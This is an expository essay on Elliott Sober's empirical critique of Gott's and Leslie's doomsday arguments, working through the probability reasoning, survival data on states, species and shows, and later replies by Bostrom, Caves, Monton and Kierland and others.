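# Elliott Sober's Empirical Critique of the Doomsday Argument: "Gott's Line and Leslie's Wedge"

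## What are the two arguments that Sober examined?

A doomsday argument is any argument that infers something about when humanity will end from our present position in its history. The philosopher of science Elliott Sober examined two in *An Empirical Critique of Two Versions of the Doomsday Argument* (*Synthese*, 2003) and named each after its author. "Gott's Line", from the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott, yields a range of years within which our species will probably die out. "Leslie's Wedge", from the philosopher John Leslie, is an argument for raising whatever probability we had given to early extinction. Both men treat our place in history as if it were a random draw. Sober argues that this is a testable empirical claim and that the evidence counts against it. If either argument worked, then as Nick Bostrom (2002) put it in *The Doomsday Argument*, a chapter of his book *Anthropic Bias*,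 we would have to accept that people have systematically overestimated the life expectancy of the species, on premises that look far too weak to support that conclusion.

### Bayes' theorem and the urn

Both arguments are easier to judge with one piece of probability theory in hand, which Bostrom illustrates with a pair of urns. They look the same from outside, but one holds ten balls numbered from 1 and the other a million. A man tosses a fair coin to choose an urn, draws one ball from it at random, and gets number 7. Before the draw he had no reason to favour either urn, so each had a *prior* probability of one half. If he has the small urn, the chance of drawing number 7 was 1/10; if he has the large one, it was 1/1,000,000. Those two figures are *likelihoods*: the likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of the evidence on the supposition that the hypothesis is true. What he wants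 is the reverse, the probability of the hypothesis now that he has the evidence, which is its *posterior* probability. Bayes' theorem connects the three. For hypotheses H1 and H2 and an observation O,

$$\frac{\Pr(H_1 \mid O)}{\Pr(H_2 \mid O)} = \frac{\Pr(O \mid H_1)}{\Pr(O \mid H_2)} \times \frac{\Pr(H_1)}{\Pr(H_2)}$$

The new odds are the old odds times the ratio of the likelihoods. The old odds here are 1 to 1 and the likelihood ratio is 100,000, so the small urn has a probability of 99.999 per cent.

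A high likelihood does not by itself make a hypothesis probable. In Sober's example, someone hears a noise in the attic. If gremlins were bowling up there, the noise would be certain, so the gremlin hypothesis has a likelihood of 1, but hardly anyone would believe it. The urn calculation also depends on how the ball was drawn. If the man had deliberately searched his urn for number 7, both likelihoods would be 1, because both urns contain that ball, and the odds would stay even.

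### Gott's Line

Gott thought of his argument in 1969, when he visited the Berlin Wall on a summer holiday. The Wall was then eight years old. In *A grim reckoning*, Gott (1997) recalled that he had no special knowledge of East-West relations. Because he had not come to see the Wall go up or come down, he assumed that he was there at a random moment in its existence. That gave him an even chance of being in the middle half of its lifetime, so he told a friend that, with 50 per cent probability, the Wall would last between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It fell 20 years later. *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (Gott, 1993), published in *Nature*, raised the confidence level to 95 per cent and applied the method to the human species.

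Sober sets the argument out in five steps, with S for whatever thing is in question:

1. An observer may treat the present moment as a random draw from the times at which S exists.
2. So the probability is 0.95 that the present moment falls in the middle 95 per cent of S's duration.
3. S began at time t0, and it is now t1.
4. So the probability is 0.95 that S will last for more than (t1 − t0)/39 and less than 39(t1 − t0) from now.
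5. So one may reasonably predict that S will end within those limits.

The number 39 comes from leaving out 5 per cent of a lifetime, half at each end, which excludes the first fortieth and the last fortieth. An observer who has just passed the first fortieth has 39 fortieths still to come, so the future is 39 times as long as the past. Just before the last fortieth, the future is 1/39 as long as the past. The philosophers Bradley Monton and Brian Kierland derive the same limits algebraically in *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age* (2006). They start from 1/40 < past/(past + future) < 39/40, take reciprocals, multiply by the past and subtract it, which gives past/39 < future < 39 × past. The physicist Carlton Caves shows in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000) that for any confidence f, the limits are (1 − f)/(1 + f) and (1 + f)/(1 − f) times the present age.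 For f = 0.5, these are the third and the triple that Gott used at the Wall. Step 1 therefore fixes a whole distribution and not just one range, which Sober later exploits.

Gott takes *Homo sapiens* to be about 200,000 years old. Dividing that age by 39 gives a lower limit of roughly 5,100 more years, and multiplying it by 39 gives an upper limit of 7.8 million. The upper limit is about 1,500 times the lower, so the forecast is not very informative, except that it all but rules out a future of billions of years. Gott found the total lifespan of 0.2 to 8 million years uncomfortably close to those of other species (*Homo erectus* lasted 1.6 million years, the average mammal species 2 million) and urged people to start a self-supporting colony on Mars while they still could.

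Gott justifies step 1 with what he calls the Copernican principle, the supposition that one's location is unlikely to be special. When Edwin Hubble found galaxies receding from ours in every direction, astronomers concluded that the view must look like that from every galaxy, rather than that we sit at the centre of a great explosion. Gott extends the principle from places to moments. Sober notes a gap between Gott's premise that our moment is not special and his conclusion that it is as good as a random sample.

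Gott says the rule does not apply in every case. A wedding guest should not use it five minutes after the vows to predict that the marriage will last about five minutes more, because guests are there "precisely to witness its beginning". (Monton and Kierland add that it would mislead even a stranger who wandered in by chance, since everyone already knows something about how long marriages last.) The rule also does not work for the age of the Universe, because intelligent observers appeared only long after the Big Bang and so see only part of the timeline. Where statistics on similar cases exist, as they do for human lifespans, Gott recommends using them. He thinks the rule is most useful for something like the human race, for which there are no actuarial data because we know of only one.

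Sober is puzzled by that last condition, because we know of only one human race but know a fair amount about how long species last. Gott's considered position is that we have no data on other *intelligent* species. When Gott (2007), in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, treated humanity as a random mammal species instead, the range was 50,000 to 7.4 million years, with almost the same upper limit but a lower limit ten times as high. More important for Sober's purpose, the wedding and the Universe are exceptions because we know from background knowledge that step 1 is false in both cases. So Gott already accepts that evidence can overturn his premise, and he and Sober disagree about what to believe when evidence seems to be missing.

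### Leslie's Wedge

Leslie's argument is based on numbers of people, whereas Gott's is based on years. According to Bostrom, the physicist Brandon Carter had the idea first but did not publish it. Leslie was the first to set it out clearly in print. In the 1990 paper that Sober quotes, Leslie imagines a very long future in which humans spread through the galaxy. He would then be an extraordinarily early human, perhaps among the first 0.00001 per cent ever to live. If the human race is about to die out, his position is ordinary, because the people alive now make up a large share of everyone who has lived so far, up to about 30 per cent by his estimate. Leslie holds that people should assume their place in history is ordinary unless they have reason to think otherwise, and so should lean towards the short future. On a graph of population against time, that short future looks like a wedge that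 is thin on the left and thick on the right, where it ends abruptly.

The name is a little misleading, since past population growth does no work in the argument, as Sober himself points out. The work is done by a sampling assumption, that one may treat one's existing now as a random draw from all the humans who ever exist. Suppose that n people have lived so far, that m1 more will live if doomsday comes soon, and that a late doomsday would add a further m2. The chance of being among the first n is n/(n + m1) if the end comes soon and n/(n + m1 + m2) if it comes late. The early end has the higher likelihood whether the past looks like a wedge or a brick. The same goes for one's exact *birth rank*, meaning one's place in the sequence of all human births, where the comparison is 1/(n + m1) against 1/(n + m1 + m2). And it goes for any pair of dates: the sooner the doomsday, the higher its likelihood.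 (This assumes that a later end means more people, which Sober grants for the sake of argument.)

In Bostrom's numerical example, humanity will total either 200 billion or 200 trillion people, and someone who has weighed the known dangers gives the smaller total a probability of 5 per cent and the larger 95 per cent. There had been about 60 billion births by the start of this century, so a person alive then has a birth rank of roughly 60 billion, which corresponds to ball 7. On a random draw, the probability of having exactly that rank is 1 in 200 billion if the total is small and 1 in 200 trillion if it is large, a ratio of 1,000. Multiplying the prior odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19, by 1,000 gives 1,000 to 19, which raises the probability of the smaller total from 5 per cent to about 98 per cent.

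Leslie argues only that the probability of the smaller total should rise, not that it should reach 98 per cent. The result depends on the prior and on the totals compared. With the same two totals, a prior of 1 per cent would rise to 91, but a prior of one in a million would rise only to about one in a thousand. If the rival to 200 billion were 400 billion, the likelihood ratio would be 2, and a prior of 5 per cent would rise to a little under 10. In *The end is nigh*, Leslie (1996) reported that his own estimate of the risk of extinction within five centuries had risen from about 5 per cent to 40, which multiplies the odds by about 13. The argument raises the probability of the smaller total for any prior short of complete certainty, unless one also accepts the Self-Indication Assumption, which holds that existing at all is evidence for a larger total.

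Leslie explains the reasoning with urn stories. In one, a ball with your name on it is the seventh drawn, which favours the hypothesis that the urn holds twenty balls over the hypothesis that it holds a thousand. Sober reads the argument as one about likelihoods because of these stories and Leslie's insistence that it only shifts probabilities. He later objects that no such drawing takes place in the human case.

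### Years or births

Gott's and Leslie's arguments differ in several ways. Gott uses how long humanity has lasted to set a minimum and a maximum for how much longer it will last, and he places us in the middle of its history. Leslie uses only the fact that he is alive now to compare an early end with a late one, and the hypothesis he favours places us near the end. Sober thinks the most basic difference is that Gott reaches a conclusion about what will probably happen, while Leslie reaches one about likelihoods and leaves each reader to supply a prior.

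Monton and Kierland argue that Gott's argument can, oddly, make people more optimistic, because it ignores their prior probabilities. Someone who thinks humanity has almost no chance of reaching its millionth year would have to raise that chance to one in five if they adopted Gott's rule, whereas Leslie's argument could only make them more pessimistic.

The two sampling assumptions also conflict. A moment drawn at random from the lifetime of the species is as likely to fall in a thinly populated stretch of prehistory as in any other stretch of the same length, whereas a person drawn at random from all births is much more likely to come from a crowded century. The two draws agree only if the number of births per year is constant, and so far it has not been. Bostrom shows how much this matters by applying Gott's rule to births. Sixty billion births to date give a range of 1.5 billion to 2.3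 trillion still to come. If population settles at 12 billion and people live for about 80 years, there will be about 150 million births a year, and the rule then gives a 75 per cent chance that the end comes within 1,200 years. Applied to years instead of births, the rule gives a 75 per cent chance that the end comes within 600,000 years.

Sober does not hold this against Leslie in particular, since he rejects Gott's assumption anyway. He takes it as a warning about the Principle of Indifference, the rule that possibilities get equal probability when no evidence favours any of them. If equal stretches of time get equal probabilities, equal numbers of births do not, and ignorance gives us no reason to prefer either assignment. The biostatistician Steven Goodman (1994), in *Future prospects discussed*, a letter to *Nature*, had already made a similar point against Gott. If we know nothing about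 how many years a thing will last, we know nothing about the cube of that number either. Applying Gott's reasoning to the cubes shrinks the factor of 39 to its cube root, about 3.4, which would give humanity between roughly 59,000 and 678,000 more years with the same 95 per cent confidence. Higher powers narrow the range towards a single value, and roots widen it towards everything from zero to infinity.

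Gott replied that not every version of the principle is fallacious and that his Copernican principle is a valid one. He also endorsed a Bayesian form of his argument, which uses the *Jeffreys prior* for the total duration T. This prior is proportional to 1/T, so it favours no particular scale. If the present is a random moment in the total duration, the likelihood of the present age is also proportional to 1/T for any T longer than that age, so the posterior falls off as 1/T². The probability that the total exceeds N years is then the present age divided by N. The total therefore has a one in forty chance of exceeding 40 times the present age, which is Gott's upper limit again.

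Monton and Kierland think the best case for the Jeffreys prior is a proof by the physicist E. T. Jaynes that it is the only prior whose predictions don't depend on when the observer arrives or on whether time is measured in minutes or years. Gott's main reason for using it was that it agrees with the Copernican principle, but Monton and Kierland point out that this is circular for anyone who wants independent grounds for his argument. The prior also does not fully answer Goodman. It keeps its form when years are replaced by their cubes, but the random draw does not, because a moment drawn uniformly over years is not drawn uniformly over their cubes or over births.

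Sober agrees with Goodman that the Principle of Indifference is invalid, but he wants a stronger criticism, because a premise with a bad justification may still be true. So he sets out to show that observation makes Gott's premise implausible for the things Gott applied it to: the Berlin Wall, the Soviet Union and the human race.

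## Does Gott's rule match how long things last?

The whole distribution that follows from Gott's premise fits in one formula. Suppose a thing is N years old. It will last more than t further years only if less than N/(N + t) of its life has gone by so far. If the present is a random draw from that life, the elapsed share is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, so

$$\Pr(\text{more than } t \text{ further years}) = \frac{N}{N+t}$$

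Under Gott's rule, anything has an even chance of lasting at least as long again as it already has. The chance of lasting a given further time falls so slowly as that time gets longer that the average remaining life is infinite. The rule also puts the risk of ending in the coming year at roughly 1 divided by the age in years, so the risk halves when the age doubles.

Sober works with a thing that is 50 years old. The table compares the correct figures with those in his preprint.

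| Further years until the end | Correct probability | Preprint's figure | Chance of lasting longer still |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1.3 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 97.5% |
| 1.3 to 2.6 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 95% |
| 2.6 to 17 | 20% | 15% | 75% |
| 17 to 33 | 15% | 20% | 60% |
| 33 to 49 | 9.5% | 9% | 50.5% |
| 49 to 51 | 1% | 2% | 49.5% |
| 51 to 75 | 9.5% | 9% | 40% |
| 75 to 150 | 15% | 20% | 25% |
| 150 to 950 | 20% | 15% | 5% |
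| 950 to 1,950 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| over 1,950 | 2.5% | 2.5% | |

The preprint's probabilities are correct in the tails, but some are wrong in the middle. Its text gives 17 to 150 years as the 40 per cent range, while the bands in its diagram for that range add up to 60 per cent. The correct figure is 50 per cent, and the true 40 per cent range is about 21 to 117 years. These errors don't affect Sober's argument, because his tests use the tails.

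### Regimes, walls and species

The Berlin Wall and the Soviet Union both ended within Gott's 95 per cent limits, and Gott counted them as successes. Sober compares this to testing whether a coin is fair by tossing it a hundred times and checking that it lands heads between 1 and 99 times. A fair coin will pass, but a coin with a 90 per cent chance of landing heads will almost always pass too. A serious test has to check the rule's more specific predictions.

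The Soviet Union was about 50 years old in 1969. If Gott's premise holds for repressive regimes, one in forty of those that reach 50 will collapse within the next 1.3 years, and one in forty will last more than another 1,950. Sober has no count of regimes to test this against, but he bets that far fewer than one in forty last that long, which seems likely.

The Berlin Wall was eight years old when Gott saw it. Sober classes it with the barriers governments put up to separate people of the same culture, and thinks it had more in common with a law against travel than with most walls. By Gott's rule, one in forty such barriers that are eight years old should last between 152 and 312 more years, and another one in forty should last longer than that. Sober doubts that so many last that long, but again gives no figures, and the answer depends a good deal on which barriers one counts.

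Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023) provide better data on states. In *The vulnerability of aging states*, they applied survival analysis, which demographers use to study human deaths, to hundreds of premodern states. The risk that a state would end rose over its first 200 years and then levelled off. Gott's formula requires that risk to fall, from about 2 per cent a year at age 50 to 0.5 per cent at age 200. The study therefore supports Sober on the main point, but gives less support to his bet about very long durations, because the levelling-off allowed some states to persist for millennia.

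Sober knew of little frequency data on species as young as 200,000 years, so he instead tested whether age has the effect that Gott's formula implies, which is that an older species will probably outlast a younger one. In 1973 the evolutionary biologist Leigh Van Valen had assembled fossil evidence that, within a taxonomic group, a genus or family is no more or less likely to die out as it gets older. Van Valen's explanation was that species keep adapting but gain no lasting advantage, because their environment keeps changing. He called this the Red Queen hypothesis, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to run as fast as she can to stay in the same place.

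Sober uses a species of bear that needs longer fur as its climate gets colder to show how a species' risk of extinction might change with age. If the fur evolves faster than the climate changes, the species may become safer as it ages. If the fur evolves too slowly, the risk grows. If the two keep pace, age makes no difference, which is Van Valen's case. Individual animals follow the second pattern, since an old bear has fewer years ahead of it than a young one. Sober argues that only observation can show which pattern holds, and he doesn't ask anyone to accept Van Valen's view in advance. He also concedes that the fossil evidence concerned genera and families, not species.

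### Random position without prediction

One set of data seemed to fit Gott's rule. When his *Nature* paper came out in May 1993, Gott listed the 44 plays and musicals then running in New York and applied his rule to each. A referee told Sober that 38 of them had closed by the start of 2002, and worked out how far through its run each had been when Gott listed it. The referee sorted the shows into twenty equal bands, from the first 5 per cent of a run to the last. Most bands held two or three shows, the fullest held four, and three were empty. The counts for each quarter of the run were 9, 11, 7 and 11. That is about as even as one could expect from 38 shows, although it leaves out the six that were still running.

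In a footnote, Sober suggests that Broadway shows may be a case where the longer something has lasted, the longer it is likely to last. The counts don't support this. Gott's date fell at an ordinary scatter of points in the shows' runs, as it would have even if a show's age were no help in predicting how much longer it would run.

Exponential lifetimes prove the point. Suppose that species appear at a steady rate and that every species faces the same constant risk λ of dying out in each year, as in Van Valen's law. The average lifetime is then 1/λ. Someone looks at whichever species exist at a random moment. Caves gives the joint probability density of the past p and the future f for a thing found in progress in this way:

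$$\lambda^2 e^{-\lambda(p+f)} = \lambda e^{-\lambda p} \times \lambda e^{-\lambda f}$$

The density splits into one factor for the past and an identical one for the future. So the two are independent, and they have the same distribution. The chance that the future is more than Y times as long as the past is

$$\int_0^\infty \lambda e^{-\lambda p}\, e^{-\lambda Y p}\, dp = \frac{1}{1+Y}$$

With Y = 39, this is one in forty, as Gott says. Across all species alive at that moment, the fraction of its lifespan that a species has already lived is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. But the chance that any particular species will last more than t further years is e^(−λt), which does not depend on its age.

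The difference is large. Take a species that is 200,000 years old, and suppose that species of its kind last a million years on average:

| | Gott's rule | Constant risk |
|---|---|---|
| Ends within 5,100 years | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| Lasts more than 200,000 more years | 50% | 82% |
| Lasts more than 1 million more years | 17% | 37% |
| Lasts more than 7.8 million more years | 2.5% | 0.04% |
| 95 per cent range | 5,100 to 7.8 million years | 25,000 to 3.7 million years |

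Of all the species alive at a given time, 95 per cent would die out within the range Gott's rule gives them, because the rule's errors at different ages cancel. For a species that is 10,000 years old, the rule gives a 95 per cent range of about 256 to 390,000 more years, but only 32 per cent of such species would die out within it. The figure is more than 99 per cent for species that are 200,000 years old and 88 per cent for those that are 5 million years old.

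Van Valen's law therefore counts against Gott's prediction from age, but not against his assumption of random position. Sober treats the two as one claim and locates the fault in Gott's first step, the random draw. But that step can be true of a whole collection of things observed at some arbitrary date. Gott goes wrong when he takes one member of the collection, looks up its age, and still reasons as if he didn't know it.

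Caves had argued this in 2000, and he explained it again with diagrams in 2008. He says that someone who learns a thing's age should start with the distribution of lifetimes they already believed in, remove the lifetimes shorter than that age, and rescale the rest. Caves describes Gott's rule for things of unknown age as true but trivial, because nobody can forecast a thing's future as a multiple of an age they don't know.

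In 1999 Caves collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to people in his physics department, and picked out the six that were more than ten years old. Gott's rule gave each of the six an even chance of reaching twice its age. Caves offered to bet Gott 1,000 dollars per dog that it would not, at two to one in Gott's favour, so by his own rule Gott would gain 3,000 dollars on average. Gott replied that he didn't do bets, and that the rule applied to a dog chosen at random from the whole list. By 2008, Caves reported, all six dogs had died before reaching twice their 1999 ages. Gott was right about a dog chosen at random, since half of a random collection of dogs will be in the first half of their lives. But this defence gave up forecasts about a particular thing whose age is known, such as the one he had made for the Berlin Wall.

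Constant risk is less of a problem for Gott if nobody knows how large the risk is. One of his critics in *Nature* had raised exponential decay as an objection. According to Caves, Gott accepted that his rule fails when the decay rate is known and applied it instead to cases where the rate is unknown. The rule can be derived for those cases by giving the rate λ a Jeffreys prior, proportional to 1/λ. For a given λ, the density of age N among things in progress is λe^(−λN), so the posterior density for the rate is Ne^(−λN). Averaging the chance of surviving a further time t, e^(−λt), over that posterior gives N/(N + t), which is Gott's formula.

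Age matters here because a thing that has lasted a long time probably faces a low risk. So Van Valen's law can refute Gott's prediction only when combined with an estimate of the risk, which fossils can provide for many groups.

### The two geysers

Monton and Kierland defend using Gott's rule in this state of ignorance, and they answer Sober directly. Monton and Sherri Roush had earlier argued against Gott's reasoning in *Gott's Doomsday Argument* (2001), but in January 2005 Monton added a note to that preprint saying he now thought Gott was mostly right.

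Monton and Kierland imagine a visitor to a park of geysers who knows nothing about how long geysers shoot. A stopwatch beside one geyser shows that it has been going for minutes, while another has been going for years. It would be no great surprise if the first stopped during the visit, but it would be remarkable if the second did. So the visitor should expect the older geyser to go on for longer, based only on the two ages.

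Sober wrote that most biologists would tell anyone without data to "go out and get some". Monton and Kierland find this unhelpful. Gott already agrees that data on lifetimes should override his rule. Such data are hard to get for some things, and even when they are easy to get, a person may need a forecast in the meantime. As they read Sober, he would make no forecast, and so would be equally unsurprised to see either geyser stop, even if one had been going for seconds and the other for millions of years. They don't accuse him of irrationality, but they think this agnosticism is hard to maintain in practice and that few people will share it.

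They also offer a reply on Sober's behalf. For all the visitor knows, nearly every geyser lasts slightly longer than the older one has lasted so far, and most of those in the park started at about the same time, so endings at that age are common. They answer that this is only one possibility and seems less likely than the many others in which the ending would be surprising.

Monton and Kierland think the dispute is about the prior. Gott has one piece of evidence, the present age, but Sober wants him to give an empirical justification for the distribution he held before he learned that age. For a visitor who knows nothing about geysers, Monton and Kierland recommend the Jeffreys prior, which gives the same numbers for 10 minutes as for 10 years.

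They also show that the rule is consistent over time. Suppose a geyser of age N is still going s minutes later. Updating the original forecast gives a chance of (N + s)/(N + s + t) that it will last t more minutes, and applying Gott's rule at the new age gives the same figure.

Caves holds that the prior has to be 1/T², not the Jeffreys 1/T, because a long-lived thing is more likely to be found in progress. Monton and Kierland reply that Gott's 1/T prior can describe the things that exist now, and so already accounts for this. Both sides agree that multiplying 1/T² by T, to allow for the better chance of coming across a long-lived thing, gives 1/T, and Caves pointed out the equivalence himself in 2008. They disagree about whether one's ignorance concerns all the geysers there will ever be or only those now erupting, and Monton and Kierland accept that rationality doesn't settle the question.

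They concede that the visitor probably knows something about geysers, at least that none on Earth is likely to outlast the Sun. Any such upper limit breaks the symmetry between scales that the Jeffreys prior requires. They call the proof behind that prior "a beautiful result" that is "not typically applicable in practice". They defend only a weaker thesis, that greater age often points to a longer future, though not by the amount Gott calculates. For example, a couple who have been married for years will probably stay together longer than a couple who married a few weeks ago. But for adult humans, greater age points to a shorter future. Whether age is informative, and in which direction, depends on the prior, which should include whatever one knows.

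That is close to Sober's own position, and the geyser example weakens it less than it first seems to. If every geyser faced the same constant risk, the stopwatches would be useless. They seem informative because we suspect that some geysers are short-lived and others durable, and a reading of several years suggests the durable kind. Monton and Kierland allow that some such inference may lie behind the intuition, just as a pyramid's age suggests that it was built well, though they insist that Gott's official argument doesn't need it. But our suspicion that things of one kind differ in durability is empirical, because it comes from long experience of geysers, pyramids, marriages and much else. Monton and Kierland do show that a person with no idea of the relevant time scale may reasonably treat age as a guide, but people who know how long mammal species tend to last are not in that position.

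### Older genera do survive better

Fossil evidence published since Sober wrote is more favourable to Gott on the direction of the effect. In *Survivorship Bias Explains Age-Dependent Extinction in Fossil Genera*, Tikhonov, Sneppen and colleagues (2026) used a large catalogue of marine genera compiled by the palaeontologist Jack Sepkoski. They found that older genera were more likely than younger ones to survive an extinction event, contrary to Van Valen's law.

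Their explanation is that, as with the durable geysers, the fragile genera go first, so the survivors are increasingly the robust ones even though none gets tougher with age. In their model, each genus starts with a fixed "toughness", and luck raises or lowers it at each extinction event. The model then removes the weakest genera, as many as actually disappeared. With the strength of luck as its only adjustable number, the model accounted for about 64 per cent of the variation in survival rates. When the researchers allowed toughness to grow or decline over time, the best fit included almost no change.

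This pattern is more compatible with Van Valen's work than it appears. He claimed a constant risk of extinction only for ecologically similar groups, and he noted in *Taxonomic Survivorship Curves* that the risk differs from one group to another. If we pool groups with different constant risks, the older lineages will come disproportionately from the safer groups. The pattern also may not be universal. Tikhonov and colleagues mention some plankton for which the risk of extinction rises with age, and Johnson (2025), in *Curve-fitting alone cannot validate neutral theory*, considers it unclear whether young species in general die out faster.

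Even a general pattern of this kind would not be enough to support Gott's formula, which requires the risk to halve every time the age doubles. These fossils also cannot test his forecast for *Homo sapiens*, because the catalogue sorts the origins and extinctions of genera into intervals with a median length of 5.75 million years, nearly thirty times as long as our species has existed.

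## Is my date of birth evidence about when humanity ends?

Sober's criticism of Leslie concerns the sampling assumption, which he labels (A), that we can treat a person's being alive now as a random draw from all the humans who ever exist. On that assumption, the chance of being among the n people born so far is n/(n + m1) if doomsday comes soon, after m1 more births, but only n/(n + m1 + m2) if it comes late, after another m2 births.

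Sober argues first that nobody has a good reason to accept (A), and then that it is false.

### Urns and chance processes

Leslie expected critics to object that no deity draws souls from an urn and puts them into bodies one after another. He replied that urns are a useful model for many things that don't involve urns, and gave two examples. In the first, Jim and Mike drive equally often in the same city, but Jim has had twenty accidents and Mike has had none. If they were equally good drivers, this would be like drawing twenty times from an urn that holds one ball for each man, replacing the ball each time, and getting Jim's ball every time. The chance of that is about one in a million. In the second, an arrow hits you as you walk around a small island, and you wonder whether someone aimed it. If it was only bad luck, it was like drawing the slip with your name on it from an urn that holds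 one slip for every square foot of the island.

Sober accepts urn models, but only where they represent an actual chance process. Jim and Mike each have some tendency to cause accidents, and the archer tends either to aim or to shoot at random. But Sober writes that "there is no such mechanism" assigning people at random to dates in human history.

Leslie's examples are also weaker support than they look, because in both the hypothesis being tested is that the draw was random. Twenty accidents are evidence that the draw between Jim and Mike is not fair, and the arrow is evidence that someone aimed it. In the doomsday argument, the random draw is a premise, and only the size of the urn is in question. The examples show how one might discover that a draw was not random, but they give no reason to presume that our own place in history is random.

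### Belief without a lottery

Leslie's argument doesn't need a mechanism if (A) is a rule about what to believe. Nick Bostrom made this reply to George Sowers, who had objected in 2002 that birth ranks cannot be random because they depend on when people are born. Bostrom, in *Beyond the Doomsday Argument*, agrees that no "time-traveling quantum stork" distributes people across history. In his view the doomsday argument rests on the Self-Sampling Assumption, the rule that one should reason as if one were a random sample from all the observers in one's reference class, meaning the group one compares oneself with. Writing Cr for credence, or degree of belief, the simplest case of the rule is

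$$\mathrm{Cr}(\text{I have } P \mid \text{a fraction } p \text{ of my reference class has } P) = p$$

In one of Bostrom's examples, 30 per cent of people carry a stretch of DNA that has no noticeable effects. Someone who hasn't been tested for it should be 30 per cent confident of carrying it, however much they differ from everyone else in other ways. Sober could accept this example, since inheritance is a chance process. Bostrom's Incubator example is harder for him to accept.

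The Incubator is a machine in a dungeon with a hundred numbered cells. It tosses a fair coin and creates ten people on tails, one in each of the first ten cells, or a hundred on heads, one in every cell. They know the set-up, but they don't learn their cell numbers until the afternoon. In the morning, Bostrom says, each of them should think heads and tails equally likely. They should also give themselves a 1 in 10 chance of being in cell 7 if the coin fell tails, and a 1 in 100 chance if it fell heads. If someone then learns that they are in cell 7 and updates by Bayes' theorem, the probability of tails rises to 10/11.

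Bostrom doesn't say whether the machine assigns the cells at random or follows a plan, because he thinks it makes no difference to what the people should believe. The coin toss is a chance event, but it doesn't determine who gets cell 7. So anyone who accepts those morning credences should think Sober's condition on urn models is too strict.

Sowers might answer that the people in the dungeon all exist at the same time, whereas human beings come one after another. So in a second version, the machine creates one person a day, in cell 1 on the first day, cell 2 on the second, and so on, and each dies before the next appears. A person's cell number then depends entirely on the date. But nobody knows the date in the morning, so they can't use it to work out their cell number, and Bostrom gives the same credences as before.

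### The amnesia chamber

The other case that Bostrom uses against Sowers comes from Leslie. As Bostrom (1996), in *Investigations into the Doomsday Argument*, describes it, you are in an isolation chamber and have forgotten your birth rank. Humanity will total either FEW people or MANY, say 100 billion or 100 trillion. If you learned that your rank was above 100 billion, you would know that MANY was true. So if you learn instead that it is below 100 billion, FEW must become more probable, since it would be incoherent to expect evidence that could count against a hypothesis but never in its favour. Call the news of a low rank e. It is certain if FEW is true, so

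$$\frac{\mathrm{Cr}(\text{MANY} \mid e)}{\mathrm{Cr}(\text{FEW} \mid e)} = \mathrm{Cr}(e \mid \text{MANY}) \times \frac{\mathrm{Cr}(\text{MANY})}{\mathrm{Cr}(\text{FEW})}$$

The probability of FEW rises whenever Cr(e | MANY) is less than 1. For it to stay the same, someone in the chamber would have to be certain that, if MANY is true, they are among the first 100 billion people. Bostrom considers that certainty unreasonable for a person who has no information about their rank.

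This argument requires only some doubt about whether one's rank is low, not a random draw, so it can't show how large the shift should be. Someone who thinks a low rank 50 per cent likely given MANY should double the odds on FEW when they learn that their rank is low. At 90 per cent, the odds should rise by only a ninth. Leslie's factor of a thousand comes from (A), which puts that probability at 0.1 per cent. So a person in the chamber could agree with Sober that (A) has no justification and still have to raise the probability of an early end somewhat.

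We aren't in the chamber, though, and most of us have always known roughly when we were born. Bostrom argues that someone who has just learned their birth rank there has the same evidence as we do, and that the order in which it arrived shouldn't matter. This can be challenged. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) treats a person's birth rank as part of the description of who exists, rather than as a separate piece of evidence. Alice, whose birth rank is k, has the same tiny probability of existing with all her particular characteristics whatever the total number of humans, as long as it is at least k. Her existence therefore rules out totals below k and leaves the relative odds of the rest unchanged. If the description leaves out her rank, her probability of existing grows in proportion to the total, N, because she could appear in any of N places. Learning her rank then brings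 in a factor of 1/N, which cancels that increase.

People who accept the Self-Indication Assumption, which treats one's own existence as evidence that more people exist in total, reach the same result. In the Incubator, they would give heads a probability of 10/11 in the morning, because heads creates ten times as many people as tails. They would return to one half on learning that they were in cell 7.

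Bostrom rejects that assumption, but he doesn't think the shift is required either. In the morning the people in the dungeon don't know their cell numbers, and by the afternoon they do. He thinks someone in cell 7 may therefore choose to compare themselves only with people who know they are in one of the first ten cells. One in ten of those people is in cell 7 however the coin fell, so the odds stay even. Someone who uses a wider comparison group gets 10/11, and Bostrom considers both answers rational. He concludes that the doomsday argument is inconclusive.

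*Against Self-Location* (2024) is closer to Sober's own reasoning. It lists the doomsday argument among several that rely on credences about who or where one is, and discusses the simulation argument in more detail. It argues that no physical process places a person in either the real world or a simulation that feels identical, so it is permissible to be confident either that one is in a simulation or that one is not. If the same goes for birth ranks, Leslie may believe (A) but can't require anyone else to.

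The missing mechanism therefore means Leslie's urn analogy doesn't give him the support he wanted, but it doesn't show that reasoning as if there had been a draw is a mistake.

### Balls that come out in order

Sowers had his own urn story, which Bostrom quotes. Your boss asks you to find out whether an urn holds ten balls or a million. You take them out one at a time and have counted seven when the boss comes back for the answer. You can say only that the urn holds at least seven. Sowers thinks our birth ranks likewise tell us only the minimum number of humans who will ever live.

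Bostrom replies that whether stopping at seven is evidence about the urn depends on how likely the boss was to return at each point. If the count was equally likely to stop at any number up to the total in the urn, stopping at seven favours the small urn as strongly as drawing ball 7 at random would. But Sowers is right about the more natural case, in which the boss's return has nothing to do with the contents of the urn. The boss is then equally likely to interrupt at seven with either urn, so the odds don't change. *Sorting out the anti-doomsday arguments* (2007), another reply to Sowers, also rejects his claim to have shown that a living person is not a random sample. It finds that his thought experiment is equivalent to an earlier one by Dennis Dieks, and leaves the status of the doomsday argument unresolved because Dieks's refutation is in dispute.

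In *A Third Route to the Doomsday Argument* (2002), the philosopher Paul Franceschi answers Sober by name, using an urn of the kind that Bostrom's reply calls for. He imagines a device that holds either 10 or 1,000 numbered balls. Someone blindly draws one ball at the start. The device then ejects ball 1, ball 2 and so on, at irregular intervals, and stops when it reaches the number drawn. If it stops at ball 5, the probability that it held 10 balls rises to about 99 per cent. The balls come out in order, but a random draw determines the last number. So the sequence of human births doesn't by itself show that a birth rank can't be random.

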